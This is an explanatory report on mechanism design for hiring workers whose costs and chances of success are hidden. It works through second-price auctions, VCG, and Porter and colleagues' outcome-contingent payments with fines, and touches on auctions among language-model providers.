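# Getting workers to report their costs and abilities truthfully when quality differs between them

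## Hiring a worker whose cost and ability are both hidden

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules for people who hold private information and act in their own interest. In an auction, for example, the seller does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder, and the rules of the sale determine whether bidders have any reason to reveal it. Procurement reverses the roles. A buyer wants a job done, several workers could do it, and each knows things about the job that the buyer does not.

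In the classical theory, only the worker's cost is hidden. But workers also differ in how well they do the job, and they often know more about that than the buyer does. Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008) model both cost and ability as hidden in *Fault tolerant mechanism design*. The buyer has a single task, worth V if someone completes it and nothing otherwise. Each worker has a success probability p and a cost c of attempting the task, which the worker bears whether or not the attempt succeeds.

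A householder has a leaking roof, and a repair that lasts the winter is worth £1,000 to her. One roofer would spend £400 on labour and materials and has a 60 per cent chance of success. Another would spend £500 and has a 90 per cent chance. The expected surplus from hiring a roofer is pV − c, where p is the chance of success, V is the value of a successful repair and c is the roofer's cost. It is £200 for the first roofer and £400 for the second. The householder would like to choose by expected surplus, but only the roofers know their costs and chances of success.

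The model treats p as a fixed trait of a worker who makes a full effort. Porter and colleagues distinguish a worker who fails despite that effort from one who fails on purpose because failing pays. Economists study the second case, in which the worker hides an action rather than a fact, as a separate problem.

### Terms

A worker's type is what the worker privately knows, here the pair (p, c). The report is what the worker tells the buyer, and it need not match the type, so the 60 per cent roofer can claim 95. An allocation rule uses the reports to decide who does the job, if anyone, for example by giving it to the worker with the lowest quote. A payment rule sets how much the buyer pays. A payment is outcome-contingent if it depends on how the work turns out, as when a householder agrees to pay half now and half after the first storm if the roof holds. The allocation rule and the payment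 rule together make up a mechanism.

Porter and colleagues consider only mechanisms that ask workers to report their types, meaning their costs and abilities. Real hiring also involves haggling, references and second visits, but they justify the restriction with the revelation principle. Under this principle, any outcome a buyer can achieve through dominant strategies in a more complicated procedure, the buyer can also achieve by asking for types under rules that make honest answers best.

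A strategy is dominant if it is at least as good as any other, whatever the other workers do. A mechanism is truthful in dominant strategies if honest reporting is a dominant strategy for every worker. A roofer who faces such a mechanism can report truthfully without guessing what competitors will report. Ex post equilibrium is a weaker standard, under which honesty is each worker's best choice whatever the others' costs and abilities are, provided the others also report honestly. The difference matters when one person's work depends on another's. A joiner who can start only after the plasterer finishes may do best to report honestly if the plasterer has done so, but may have reason to misreport if the plasterer has not.

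Individual rationality means that an honest worker expects not to lose by taking part. If quoting for the roof cost more than a roofer could expect to earn from it, good roofers would stay away. Porter and colleagues still allow an honest worker to end up out of pocket after an unlucky failure. They also assume that workers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about their average profit and not about its swings. A mechanism is efficient if it yields the assignment with the highest total expected surplus, which for the roof means hiring the £500 roofer. Payments do not affect this total because they only move money from householder to roofer.

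### Paying the second-lowest bid

Suppose for now that no worker ever fails, so p is 1 for everyone and only cost is hidden. The efficient choice is then the worker with the lowest cost, as long as that cost is below V. If the buyer invites sealed bids, hires the lowest bidder and pays the amount bid, a roofer whose cost is £400 gains nothing by bidding £400. Every roofer will therefore add a margin, and its size will depend on guesses about the rivals. If those guesses differ, the job can go to a roofer whose cost isn't the lowest.

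The remedy, a second-price reverse auction, goes back to William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). The buyer hires the lowest bidder and pays them the second-lowest bid. The buyer sets V as a ceiling, hiring nobody if no bid is below it and paying V if only one is.

To see why bidding one's cost is a dominant strategy, take the roofer whose cost is £400, and let r be the lowest competing bid, or V if V is lower. Suppose the roofer considers bidding £480 instead. Then r can be below £400, between £400 and £480, or above £480.

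- If r is below £400, the roofer loses the job with either bid and earns nothing.
- If r is above £480, the roofer wins with either bid and receives r in both cases.
- If r lies in between, say at £450, an honest bid wins a £400 job for £450, while the padded bid loses it.

So padding never helps and sometimes loses the roofer a profitable job. Bidding too low, say £350, changes the outcome only when r is between £350 and £400, and then the roofer wins a job that pays less than it costs to do. If r is £370, the roofer loses £30. Neither kind of misreporting helps because the roofer's bid affects only whether they win, not how much they are paid if they win.

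Vickrey also saw that the second-price rule spares bidders the work of studying the whole market and everyone's likely tactics, which ordinary tendering requires. He noted that the argument assumes bidders do not collude. If the runner-up agrees to bid £900 instead of £500, the winner collects £900 and the two can share the extra £400. He also worried that a dishonest agent running the auction for someone else might take a bribe to misstate the price.

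A winner who is paid £500 for work it would have done for £400 would have bid more than £400 under a rule that paid bidders what they asked, so the buyer could not have counted on paying £400. In the textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, Nisan works through the reverse case, a sale to two bidders who each have a value drawn at random between 0 and 1. When the winner pays its own bid, each bidder does best to bid half its value. The seller then receives one third on average, the same as under the second-price rule.

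That equality holds on average among similar bidders, so it doesn't protect a buyer who faces one worker with a large advantage. Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, adapt the second-price reverse auction to the market for large language models, where companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. In their illustration, two companies offer answers of similar quality at posted prices of 6 and 7 cents a token, with costs of 1 and 4 cents. A user who picks the lower posted price pays 6 cents. The auction would lower the price to 4 cents, the runner-up's cost, and leave the winner a margin of 3 cents. In their experiments, users sometimes paid less than under fixed prices, but sometimes paid more when one company had much lower costs than its nearest qualified rival.

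### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule

The second-price auction is a special case of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which covers any number of tasks and participants. Clarke in 1971 and Groves in 1973 supplied the parts that go beyond Vickrey's auction. The mechanism chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and pays each participant the difference its presence makes to the total reported value of everyone else.

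As a formula, let x be the allocation with the highest total value according to the reports, and let y be the best allocation that gives worker i nothing to do. For any allocation, let S be the total reported value to everybody except i, with the buyer's V included and the other workers' costs subtracted. Then

payment to worker i = S(x) − S(y)

When no roofer ever fails, this rule gives the same result as the auction. Suppose three such roofers have costs of £400, £500 and £650. Under x, the first gets the job, and the total value to everyone except the first roofer is the householder's £1,000, so S(x) = £1,000. Without the first roofer, the job would go to the second, so S(y) = £1,000 − £500 = £500. The first roofer is therefore paid S(x) − S(y) = £500, which is the second-lowest bid.

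Honesty is a dominant strategy here. If worker i gets the job, its profit is the payment less its own cost, or S(x) − c − S(y). The first two terms add up to the total value of x to everyone, including worker i, at i's true cost. The last term does not depend on i's report. Worker i therefore wants the buyer to choose the allocation with the highest total value at i's true cost, and the buyer does so when i reports that cost honestly. A false report can only lead the buyer to an allocation with a lower total value, which also lowers worker i's profit.

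Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* shows that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only mechanism that makes honest reports a dominant strategy, always reaches an efficient allocation and involves no payments to or from losers. The paper also explains why so few people use it. Suppose two radio licences are for sale. One bidder will pay 2 billion dollars for the pair and nothing for a single licence, while two others will each pay 2 billion for one. VCG gives a licence to each of the latter two and charges them nothing, because neither one's presence reduces the value the other bidders get. Two bidders with much lower values could also agree to bid 2 billion each and get the licences for free, and so could a single bidder who entered under two names. These problems arise when bidders want packages, so they do not occur when one buyer has one roof to mend.

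### Why ability is different from cost

The second-price auction and VCG both rely on the assumption of private values, which means that each participant's private information affects only that participant's own payoff. A roofer's cost satisfies this assumption. If two roofers never fail, the householder gets the same sound roof from either, and the difference between their costs of £400 and £500 affects only the roofers' own payoffs.

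Ability breaks the assumption because p affects what the householder gets but not what the roofer spends on the attempt. Porter and colleagues point out that in the standard setting a worker's type shapes only the worker's preferences over results, while here it "now directly affects the outcome". A buyer who hires on price alone ignores ability. If the buyer instead asks for p and feeds the answers into VCG, the term S(x), which was supposed to contain only what matters to other people, contains the worker's own claim about p multiplied by V. A higher claim then brings a higher payment, so even a roofer whose repairs often leak will report p = 1.

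Values are interdependent when one participant's private information changes what an allocation is worth to another. Nisan warns that most of the standard results "cease holding" in that case. In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) show that when private information has several dimensions, as the pair (p, c) does, efficient mechanisms exist only in exceptional cases, such as private values. This is true even if honesty has to be optimal only on average, given what each participant believes about the others.

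Delaying the final payments gets around the earlier impossibility results. *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) points out that those results assume participants cannot observe their payoffs from the decision before payments are settled. An efficient mechanism exists if the allocation comes first, participants then observe their own payoffs, and the final payments come last. The householder who settles the bill in spring follows this order. She can see whether the roof leaked, so she no longer has to rely on the roofer's report of p. Porter and colleagues repair VCG by making the payment depend on whether the roof leaked.

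### What the buyer can observe, and when

How widely the fix applies depends on what the buyer can learn about quality, and when. At one extreme, the buyer knows quality in advance. Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026), in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, point out that a buyer of data can sometimes test suppliers on public benchmark tasks. Only cost is then hidden, and a second-price auction adjusted for quality gets suppliers to report it truthfully. Other buyers pay to vet suppliers before the auction, or rely on reputation and the threat of ending a long relationship.

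More often, the buyer can judge quality only after the work is done, and not always clearly. It is easy to tell whether a roof leaks, but other work is harder to judge. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a film studio that hires a data centre to render images. The data centre believes the images were good enough for a feature film, and the studio believes they were not. The two sides disagree about p without either of them lying, and the studio may want to hear from others who have used the same centre.

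When the same kind of job comes up many times, the buyer doesn't need workers to report their ability. The platform designed by Rontogiannis and colleagues grades each answer, keeps a running average for every company and stops sending questions to those that clearly fall below a quality threshold, so the companies bid on cost alone. Some questions go to low-quality companies before the platform drops them, and the method needs a reliable grader.

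Part of the original difficulty returns when the grader is unreliable. Hu and colleagues consider a buyer whose only check is a statistical test on the delivered data, which an honest seller can fail by chance and a dishonest one can pass. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) considers a buyer who pays according to an automatic evaluator that makes mistakes. A company will then base its bid on the chance that the evaluator accepts its answer, which may differ from the chance that the answer is right.

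If the buyer never observes anything about quality, before or after the job, payments cannot give workers a reason to report their ability truthfully. Two roofers with the same cost but different chances of success would earn the same from any given report, so neither would have a reason to report differently from the other.

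## What goes wrong when jobs go to the lowest bid

A buyer who cannot see workers' ability might hire whoever is cheapest, or might ask the workers how good they are and believe them. Porter and colleagues give a small example that we can use to try both approaches. A completed task is worth 210 to the buyer, which I will read as pounds, and three workers could attempt it.

| | Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Expected surplus |
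|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | £30 | 50% | £75 |
| Worker 2 | £100 | 100% | £110 |
| Worker 3 | £60 | 90% | £129 |

Worker 3 should get the job. Worker 1 is cheap but fails half the time. Worker 2 never fails but costs £40 more than worker 3, whose one-in-ten chance of failure costs the buyer only £21 on average.

### Paying the lowest bidder whatever happens

Suppose the buyer runs a second-price reverse auction and pays the winner whether or not the work succeeds. The workers bid £30, £100 and £60, worker 1 wins, and the buyer pays the second-lowest bid, £60. The expected surplus is £75, which is £54 less than worker 3 would have produced. Worker 1 keeps £30 of the surplus and the buyer gets £45 on average, though half the time the work fails and the buyer still pays £60.

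Bidding one's true cost is still a dominant strategy. The worker is paid whether or not the job succeeds, so the chance of success doesn't affect the worker's profit, and the argument for honest bids is the same as in an auction without failures. The buyer learns all three costs correctly but still hires the wrong worker, because the auction ignores quality.

The £210 ceiling on bids does little to protect the buyer either. Suppose a fourth worker has a cost of £25 and a 5 per cent chance of success. Hiring this worker produces an expected surplus of minus £14.50, yet the worker would win the auction and collect £30, and the buyer would lose £19.50 on average. Ramchurn and colleagues give a similar example of an invented company, PoorRender Ltd, which keeps winning a film studio's work on price. It often fails to finish because it has too few staff, which it knew before it bid. Where good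 work costs more to produce, as it often does in public contracts, the lowest bid is even more likely to come from a poor supplier.

A buyer who can measure ability separately can keep the auction but admit only workers above a quality threshold, as Rontogiannis and colleagues do for language models. A threshold of 80 per cent would exclude worker 1, so worker 3 would win and receive £100. The outcome depends on the threshold, since only worker 2 would qualify at 95 per cent and worker 1 would win again at 40 per cent.

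### Paying the lowest bidder only on success

The buyer could instead pay only if the task succeeds. The lowest bidder would still win, and the price would still be the second-lowest bid.

If the lowest competing bid is r, a worker who wins now expects a profit of pr − c, which is positive only when r is above c/p. As in the ordinary auction, bidding c/p is therefore a dominant strategy, because it wins exactly when winning is profitable. If worker 1 bid its cost of £30 against a rival's £50, it would win, receive £50 half the time, and lose £5 on average.

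So worker 1 bids £60, worker 2 bids £100 and worker 3 bids £66.67. Worker 1 wins again, and the expected surplus is again £75. The buyer's share rises to £71.67 because the buyer now pays £66.67 half the time instead of £60 every time. Worker 1 keeps the other £3.33.

The cost per success is c/p, which is £60 for Worker 1, who needs two £30 attempts on average to succeed once. Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, call this the worker's critical value because it is the smallest payment for success that makes an attempt worthwhile. Their model also allows for a worker who accepts the job and then makes no effort, a possibility Porter and colleagues set aside. If the £60 were paid whatever the result, such a worker would take it and do nothing. Paying the winner only on success, and at least its critical value, gives it a reason to try.

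Bidding by cost per success removes the worst errors. The imaginary fourth worker would have to bid £500, well over the ceiling. In general, pV − c is positive exactly when c/p is below V, so a ceiling of V now excludes everyone who is not worth hiring. Ramchurn and colleagues compare a data centre that costs £10 and always succeeds with one that costs £5 and succeeds a tenth of the time. The second centre wins when bids are based on cost alone, but loses when they are based on cost per success, because it would have to bid £50 against the first centre's £10.

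Why does worker 1 still beat worker 3? The expected surplus can be written as

pV − c = p(V − c/p)

The term in brackets, the gain from each success, is £150 for worker 1, £110 for worker 2 and about £143 for worker 3. The auction ranks workers by this term alone and leaves out p, the chance that the buyer gets the gain. Worker 1 would be the best choice if the buyer could have the job attempted until it succeeded, with no cost of delay and a fresh chance each time. With one attempt, worker 3 is better than worker 1, because nine tenths of £143 is more than half of £150.

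### A prize for the worker who claims to be most reliable

Price alone leaves out ability, so the buyer might ask about ability directly. If costs are zero for now, only the chance of success, p, matters, and worker 2 is the best choice, with an expected surplus of £210. The buyer asks each worker for their p, hires whoever reports the highest, and pays them a fixed prize of £50 if they succeed.

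If everyone is honest, worker 1 gets nothing. Worker 1 risks nothing by claiming to be certain of success (p = 1), and might then get the job, which would earn them £25 on average. Worker 3 has the same reason to exaggerate. So all three workers claim p = 1, the buyer has to choose at random, and the expected surplus falls to £168.

The prize depends on the outcome, so a reliable worker collects it more often, but an unreliable worker also gains from a chance at it. Porter, Ronen and colleagues note in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (2013, an online reissue of their 2002 conference paper) that workers with no costs would claim to be certain of success under any rule whose payments are never negative.

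Taking reported costs into account again does not help. In the journal version, Porter and colleagues consider a buyer who chooses the highest reported surplus and pays a flat £200 for each completed task. In the three-worker example, worker 1 would expect a profit of £70 from the job, worker 2 £100 and worker 3 £120. All three want the job, and their reports don't change the £200 payment, so each does best to report zero cost and certain success. The buyer loses the honest cost reports that the simple auction produced.

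### Applying the VCG formula to the reports

A more careful buyer would keep the VCG formula, which pays a worker the difference its presence makes to everyone else. The buyer would ask each worker for its cost c and ability p, hire the one with the highest reported surplus, and calculate the payment from the reports.

If everyone is honest, worker 3 gets the job. The buyer's expected value is 0.9 × £210 = £189, and without worker 3 the best available surplus would be worker 2's £110. The payment is the difference, £79, which gives worker 3 a profit of £19. If worker 3 claims to be certain of success, the £189 becomes £210, the payment rises to £100 and the profit rises to £40. Overstating the chance of success by ten percentage points therefore earns worker 3 an extra £21 (0.1 × £210) without improving the work.

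Worker 1 gains even more. It gets no job when everyone reports honestly. If it claims to be certain of success while the others report honestly, its reported surplus is £180, which beats worker 3's £129, and the buyer pays it £210 − £129 = £81 for an attempt that costs £30. Ramchurn and colleagues get the same result with an example in which a contractor with an even chance of success claims to be certain, takes a £300 job from one with a 90 per cent chance, and collects £180 for work that costs £100.

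Claiming p = 1 and reporting cost honestly is a dominant strategy here. Each extra pound of expected value that a winning worker claims through p adds a pound to the payment, while the reported cost affects only whether the worker wins. Once all three claim p = 1, their reported surpluses are £180, £110 and £150. Worker 1 wins and the buyer pays £210 − £150 = £60, as in the auction that ignored ability. This happens with any set of workers, because V minus cost ranks them by cost alone. Chen and colleagues, designing an auction for language models, reject payments based on a company's own estimate of its success for the same reason.

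| Rule | What workers report | Who gets the job | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bid wins, payment in any case | True cost | Worker 1 | £75 out of £129 |
| Lowest bid wins, payment on success | Cost per success | Worker 1 | £75 out of £129 |
| Highest claimed p wins, fixed prize on success (no costs) | p = 1 | Any of the three, by lot | £168 out of £210 |
| Highest claimed surplus wins, VCG payment from reports | True cost and p = 1 | Worker 1 | £75 out of £129 |

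Some of the false reports in the table do more harm than others. When worker 1 bids £60 for a job that costs it £30, the buyer can still make sense of the bid, because £60 would have been the honest answer if the buyer had asked for the lowest acceptable price for a finished job. Rewording the question that way would make the bid truthful but wouldn't reduce the inefficiency. The three identical claims of certainty are more damaging, because the buyer learns nothing from them about who is good at the work.

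### Why a payment that ignores the outcome cannot reveal ability

No formula that pays the same amount for success and failure would do better than VCG, because a good worker and a bad one who submit the same report would earn the same, as with the two roofers of equal cost.

If the other workers' reports stay fixed, each report leads to some chance x of getting the job and some average payment t, so the worker's expected profit is

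t − xc

and p does not appear in it. If some report is strictly best for a worker with a cost of £60 and a 50 per cent chance of success, it is also strictly best for one with the same cost and a 90 per cent chance, so no rule can give each a positive reason to report its own p.

Workers who are indifferent between two offers might reveal their ability truthfully, but a small difference in cost removes the indifference. Suppose the buyer offers £70 for doing the job or £10 for staying at home. A worker with a cost of £60 makes £10 either way, so the able ones could take the job and the others could stay at home. But every worker with a cost below £60 wants the job, however bad they are at it, and every worker with a cost above £60 prefers to stay at home, however good they are.

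A longer list of offers can create more costs at which good and bad workers have different chances of getting the job, but these costs can't form a range. As a worker's cost rises, the chance of getting the job can only fall, and by at most 1 in total. Each cost where the chances differ uses up some of that fall, so such costs can only be isolated points.

Hiring worker 2 would give an expected surplus of £110, so the buyer should instead hire a worker with a 90 per cent chance of success whenever that worker's cost is below £79. The buyer should never hire a worker with a 50 per cent chance, who produces only £105 on average even before costs. To hire efficiently, the buyer therefore needs to tell these two types of worker apart at every cost from zero to £79, not just at isolated points.

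Jehiel and Moldovanu prove a more general version. No efficient mechanism is truthful if someone holds information that matters for the right decision and affects others, but has no direct effect on that person's own payoff. They place no limit on total payments, so a buyer cannot avoid the problem by spending more. They assume that each participant's information is independent of everyone else's. If a roofer could infer something about its rivals' reports from its own skill, a buyer could in principle exploit the connection, but Jehiel and Moldovanu observe that the known mechanisms for doing so are unintuitive and may need unlimited payments.

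### Why paying only on success is not enough

When payment depends on the outcome, workers with the same cost but different abilities can value the same offer differently. Suppose a job costs each of two workers £60. A promise of £100 on success is worth £50 to the one who succeeds half the time and £90 to the one who succeeds 90% of the time. The problem remains when the less able worker also has the lower cost.

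Suppose the buyer is choosing between worker 2 and another worker, who could be the same type as worker 1 or worker 3. The buyer wants to hire the other worker if they are like worker 3, and worker 2 if they are like worker 1. Someone like worker 3, with a cost of £60 and a 90 per cent chance of success, will accept only a success payment of at least £66.67. But at that payment someone like worker 1, with a cost of £30 and a 50 per cent chance, expects a profit of £3.33 and so will claim to be like worker 3. The same happens at any higher payment, so no success payment attracts only the better type.

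Bollini and colleagues prove in general that if the buyer pays only on success, and pays nothing to workers who don't get the job, then under any truthful mechanism a worker's chance of getting the job cannot rise with its cost per success. Their buyer wants the highest profit and knows how likely each type is. This knowledge helps to some extent, because the buyer can favour a worker whose low cost per success usually comes with high ability. With N workers and K possible types for each, the buyer can always secure at least 1/(NK) of the profit available to someone who knew every type, simply by choosing one worker and one success payment in advance. In the worst cases, no truthful mechanism does much better.

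The buyer could pay workers not to take the job. With a success payment of £80, the worse type expects a profit of £10 and the better type £12, so if the buyer offered £11 for staying away, the worse type would accept it and the better type would take the job. But people who never intended to do the job could also claim the £11. The buyer can get the same separation by subtracting £11 from every payment, so that a worker who stays away gets nothing, one who succeeds gets £69, and one who fails pays £11. The better type then expects to gain £1 and the worse type to lose £1.

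Ma, Parkes and Robu (2017), in *Generalizing Demand Response Through Reward Bidding*, use a fine in a different market, in which an electricity grid pays consumers such as factories to cut their use when supply is short. Everyone faces the same fine z for failing to respond, and consumers compete on the smallest reward they would accept. For a worker with a fixed cost and chance of success, that reward is

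(c + (1 − p)z) / p

which is the cost per success when the fine is zero. A fine of £20 raises worker 1's smallest acceptable reward to £80 and worker 3's only to £68.89, while worker 2, who never fails, still asks for £100. Worker 3 now wins. It receives £80 on success, pays £20 on failure, and expects a profit of £10.

Any fine between £7.50 and £300 would give the job to worker 3 in this example, but a buyer who does not know the types cannot count on such a wide range. If worker 2's cost were £75, worker 2 would be the best choice, with an expected surplus of £135, but a fine of £20 would still give the job to worker 3. The fine would have to be above £75 for worker 2 to get the job. Ma and colleagues want a small group of consumers that will meet a target reduction with a given probability, rather than the largest surplus. In their model, a larger reward also makes a consumer more likely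 to respond.

An earlier design that they describe fixes the reward and has consumers compete on the largest fine they would accept. That favours reliability too strongly for the buyer here. With a reward of £120, worker 1 would accept a fine of up to £60 and worker 3 one of up to £480, but worker 2 would accept any fine and so would win, for an expected surplus of £110. Porter and colleagues' mechanism calculates both the reward and the fine from what the other workers report, so the buyer doesn't have to guess either.

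## One task and a worker who may fail

Porter and colleagues call their rule for a single job SingleTask. Each worker reports a cost c and a chance of success p, and the buyer works out the expected surplus pV − c from each report. The buyer gives the job to the worker with the highest surplus, or leaves it undone if no surplus is above zero. The other workers receive nothing.

What the winner receives depends on the result. Let W be the highest surplus among the other workers' reports, or zero if none of them is positive. Then

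payment on success = V − W

payment on failure = −W

A negative payment is a fine, so a winner who fails pays the buyer W.

In the example with three workers, V is £210 and worker 3 wins with a surplus of £129. The best surplus without worker 3 is worker 2's, so W is £110. Worker 3 receives £100 on success and pays £110 on failure. The average payment to worker 3 is 0.9 × £100 − 0.1 × £110 = £79, which leaves an expected profit of £19 after the £60 cost of the attempt.

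The VCG formula also gave £79 when everyone was honest, but it multiplied V by the worker's own claim about p. SingleTask replaces the claim with the result, so the worker gets all of V on success and none of it on failure. The worker still gets pV on average, but p is now the real chance of success, which no report can change.

SingleTask can also be read as an ordinary second-price sale in which the buyer sells the right to attempt the job and collect £210 if the attempt succeeds. That right is worth pV − c to a worker, which is £75, £110 and £129 for the three workers. Worker 3 bids the most and owes the second-highest bid, £110, whether or not the attempt succeeds. On success the buyer deducts the £110 from the £210 and pays worker 3 £100. On failure worker 3 owes the buyer £110. Ability no longer causes interdependent values, because a worker's chance of success affects only what the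 right is worth to that worker, so Vickrey's argument applies again.

### Why honest reports are best

To prove that honesty is a dominant strategy, take any worker and hold the other workers' reports fixed, whether they are true or not. This fixes W. If the worker gets the job, its expected profit is

p(V − W) + (1 − p)(−W) − c = pV − c − W

and if it doesn't, its profit is zero. The worker's own report appears in neither amount. It only decides which of the two the worker gets. An honest worker gets the job when pV − c is above W and misses it when pV − c is below W, so it gets the job exactly when the job is profitable, and no false report can do better.

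Suppose worker 1 again claims to be certain of success. Its reported surplus rises to £180 and it gets the job, with W now equal to worker 3's £129. It receives £81 on success and pays £129 on failure, so its expected profit is 0.5 × £81 − 0.5 × £129 − £30, a loss of £54. Under the VCG formula, worker 1 earned £51 from the same lie. The loss equals the surplus given up when worker 1 does the job instead of worker 3, so worker 1 bears the full cost of the bad choice it causes.

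Individual rationality follows from the same formula. An honest worker gets the job only if pV − c is at least W, so it never expects a loss, though it may still lose money if it fails. Worker 3 gains £40 nine times in ten and loses £170 one time in ten, because it then pays both the fine and the cost of the failed attempt.

The buyer ends up with W whether or not the work succeeds, as Porter and colleagues show in their 2002 version. On success the buyer has work worth V and pays V − W for it. On failure the buyer has no work but collects a fine of W. W is never below zero because the buyer can always leave the job undone. In the example the buyer has £110 in both cases, and worker 3 carries all the risk.

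All this relies on an honest buyer. A buyer who alone decides what counts as success could keep good work, call it a failure and collect the fine, which would bring in £320 instead of £110. A buyer could also invent a rival with a surplus of £128 and leave worker 3 with a profit of £1. Porter and colleagues' model excludes both tricks because it assumes that the buyer follows the rule and that everyone can see whether the task succeeded. Work that is hard to judge raises further problems, which the report covers when it discusses language models.

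### Two separate projects

The method extends to any number of jobs if the buyer's value for a set of finished jobs is the sum of their separate values and no job has to wait for another. Porter and colleagues call this version MultipleTask. The buyer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported surplus. Each worker then receives the expected total surplus of everyone else, given which of its own jobs succeeded, minus the highest total surplus the others could have produced without it.

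Their example is a company with two projects to outsource and two contractors.

| | First contractor | Second contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Project A, worth £300 | Cost £100, success 80%, surplus £140 | Cost £80, success 70%, surplus £130 |
| Project B, worth £200 | Cost £100, success 80%, surplus £60 | Cost £90, success 90%, surplus £90 |

Project A should go to the first contractor and project B to the second, for a total expected surplus of £230. Without the first contractor, the second would do both projects, and the total would be £130 + £90 = £220.

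If the first contractor succeeds, the company gets £300 from project A and expects 0.9 × £200 = £180 from project B, which costs the second contractor £90. Everyone else's total is therefore £300 + £180 − £90 = £390, and the first contractor receives £390 − £220 = £170. If the first contractor fails, everyone else's total is £180 − £90 = £90, and it pays a fine of £220 − £90 = £130. Its expected profit is 0.8 × £170 − 0.2 × £130 − £100 = £10.

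SingleTask gives the same figures when the company applies it to project A alone, because V is £300 and W is the second contractor's £130. For project B, the second contractor would receive £140 on success, pay £60 on failure, and expect a profit of £30. The company keeps £130 from project A and £60 from project B, £190 in all, whether or not the projects succeed.

The first contractor's payment depends on the second contractor's reported chance of success on project B, but not on whether project B succeeds. So if the second contractor exaggerates and then fails, the first still receives £170 for a successful project A. Its profit never depends on the other contractor's true ability, and honesty remains a dominant strategy. Porter and colleagues prove that this no longer holds for linked jobs, which the next section covers.

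### What the buyer learns from the reports

SingleTask has each worker report a chance of success and a cost, but it uses only the surplus calculated from them. Worker 3 could report a 90 per cent chance of success and a cost of £60, certain success and a cost of £81, or a 70 per cent chance and a cost of £18. All three reports give a surplus of £129, so they lead to the same allocation and payments. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy only in the weak sense that no other report does better.

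A worker who doesn't know W has a good reason to report the surplus accurately. If it overstates the surplus, it may win a job that loses money, and if it understates the surplus, it may miss a profitable one. But it never has a reason to divide the surplus correctly between ability and cost, so the buyer could just as well ask for the surplus directly.

That is enough to choose who does the job, but a buyer may want to know the chance of success for other reasons, such as deciding whether to keep a bucket under the roof. The reports are also hard to reuse. On a similar job worth £500, a worker with a 90 per cent chance of success and a cost of £60 would produce a surplus of £390, while one with certain success and a cost of £81 would produce £419. The buyer could get around this by asking workers for both p and their cost before announcing V. Because surplus rises linearly with V, with slope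 p, a worker who misreports either number then risks losing money at some values of V.

A single number still puts a lower limit on a worker's chance of success. Since costs cannot be negative, a worker with a true surplus of £129 on a job worth £210 must have at least a 129/210, or 61 per cent, chance of success. Ma, Robu and colleagues use a similar bound in *Incentivizing Reliability in Demand-Side Response*, for the earlier electricity design in which consumers compete on the largest fine they would accept. A consumer who accepts a fine z alongside a reward R must have at least a z/(z + R) chance of responding, because otherwise they would expect to lose money even if responding cost nothing.

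In their example the reward is 6, and the consumers respond with probabilities of 90, 70 and 60 per cent. Preparing costs each of them 1 and responding costs another 1. The largest fines they would accept are 35, 8.3 and 5, so the grid infers that their chances of responding are at least 85, 58 and 45 per cent. If the grid needs to be 75 per cent sure of a response, it selects the first consumer alone. If it needs to be 90 per cent sure, the first consumer would be enough, but the grid cannot tell this from the bid and must select more consumers.

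### Paying for an accurate forecast

A buyer who wants the exact probability can use a proper scoring rule, which is a payment for a forecast that gives the forecaster the highest average payment for an honest answer. If the honest answer is the only best one, the rule is strictly proper. A common example is quadratic. Suppose a worker forecasts a chance of success q and then attempts the job, and the buyer pays

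£100 × (1 − (1 − q)²) on success

£100 × (1 − q²) on failure

A worker whose true chance of success is p loses £100 × (p − q)² on average by forecasting q instead of p. Worker 3's chance is 90 per cent. If it forecasts 90 per cent, it receives £99 on success and £19 on failure, which averages £91. If it forecasts 80 or 100 per cent, the average falls to £90.

The rule doesn't reveal cost, because a worker who attempts the job bears the same cost whatever it forecasts. Two workers with a 90 per cent chance of success, one with a cost of £60 and the other with a cost of £20, each forecast 90 per cent and receive £91 on average. Their costs would matter only if the buyer offered so little that the higher-cost worker refused the job.

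The buyer also cannot simply give the job to whoever makes the highest forecast, because a worker may exaggerate to win it. Worker 1 has an even chance of success and a cost of £30. If it were sure to get the job, an honest forecast would earn it £75 on average, a profit of £45. A forecast of 100 per cent lowers the average payment to £50, but the remaining £20 profit is better than honestly forecasting 50 per cent and not getting the job.

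*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) treats mechanisms and scoring rules as cases of one problem. In both, a worker's report picks a contract from a menu, and each contract's expected value is a straight line when plotted against the worker's chance of success. An honest worker gets the best contract on the menu, so its expected payoff follows the upper edge of these lines, which is a convex curve. Under the quadratic rule the curve bends everywhere, so each chance of success has its own best contract. Under SingleTask the curve has two straight parts, one for workers who get the job and one for workers who don't, and the same contract is best for everyone on the same part.

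The two rules can be combined at little cost. Suppose the buyer runs SingleTask but deducts £1 × (1 − q)² from the winner's payment on success and £1 × q² on failure, where q is the winner's reported chance of success. An honest worker whose chance is p loses p(1 − p) pounds on average, which is never more than £0.25. Before comparing the reported surpluses, the buyer subtracts from each one the average loss implied by that worker's reported chance. The earlier proof of honesty still works, and the winner now has a strict incentive to report its true chance of success. The incentive is weak, since worker 3 would lose only a penny on average by claiming certainty. Larger deductions would strengthen it but would also distort the choice of worker more.

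### Fines for honest failure

Even if worker 3 does its best, it has a one in ten chance of paying a £110 fine on top of the £60 it spent on the work. Porter and colleagues concede that such fines may be undesirable, and write that they do not know how to deal with them or minimise the workers' risk. The fine equals the next best worker's surplus, so it rises with competition. If worker 2's surplus were £125 instead of £110, worker 3 would receive £85 on success and pay £125 on failure, for an expected profit of £4.

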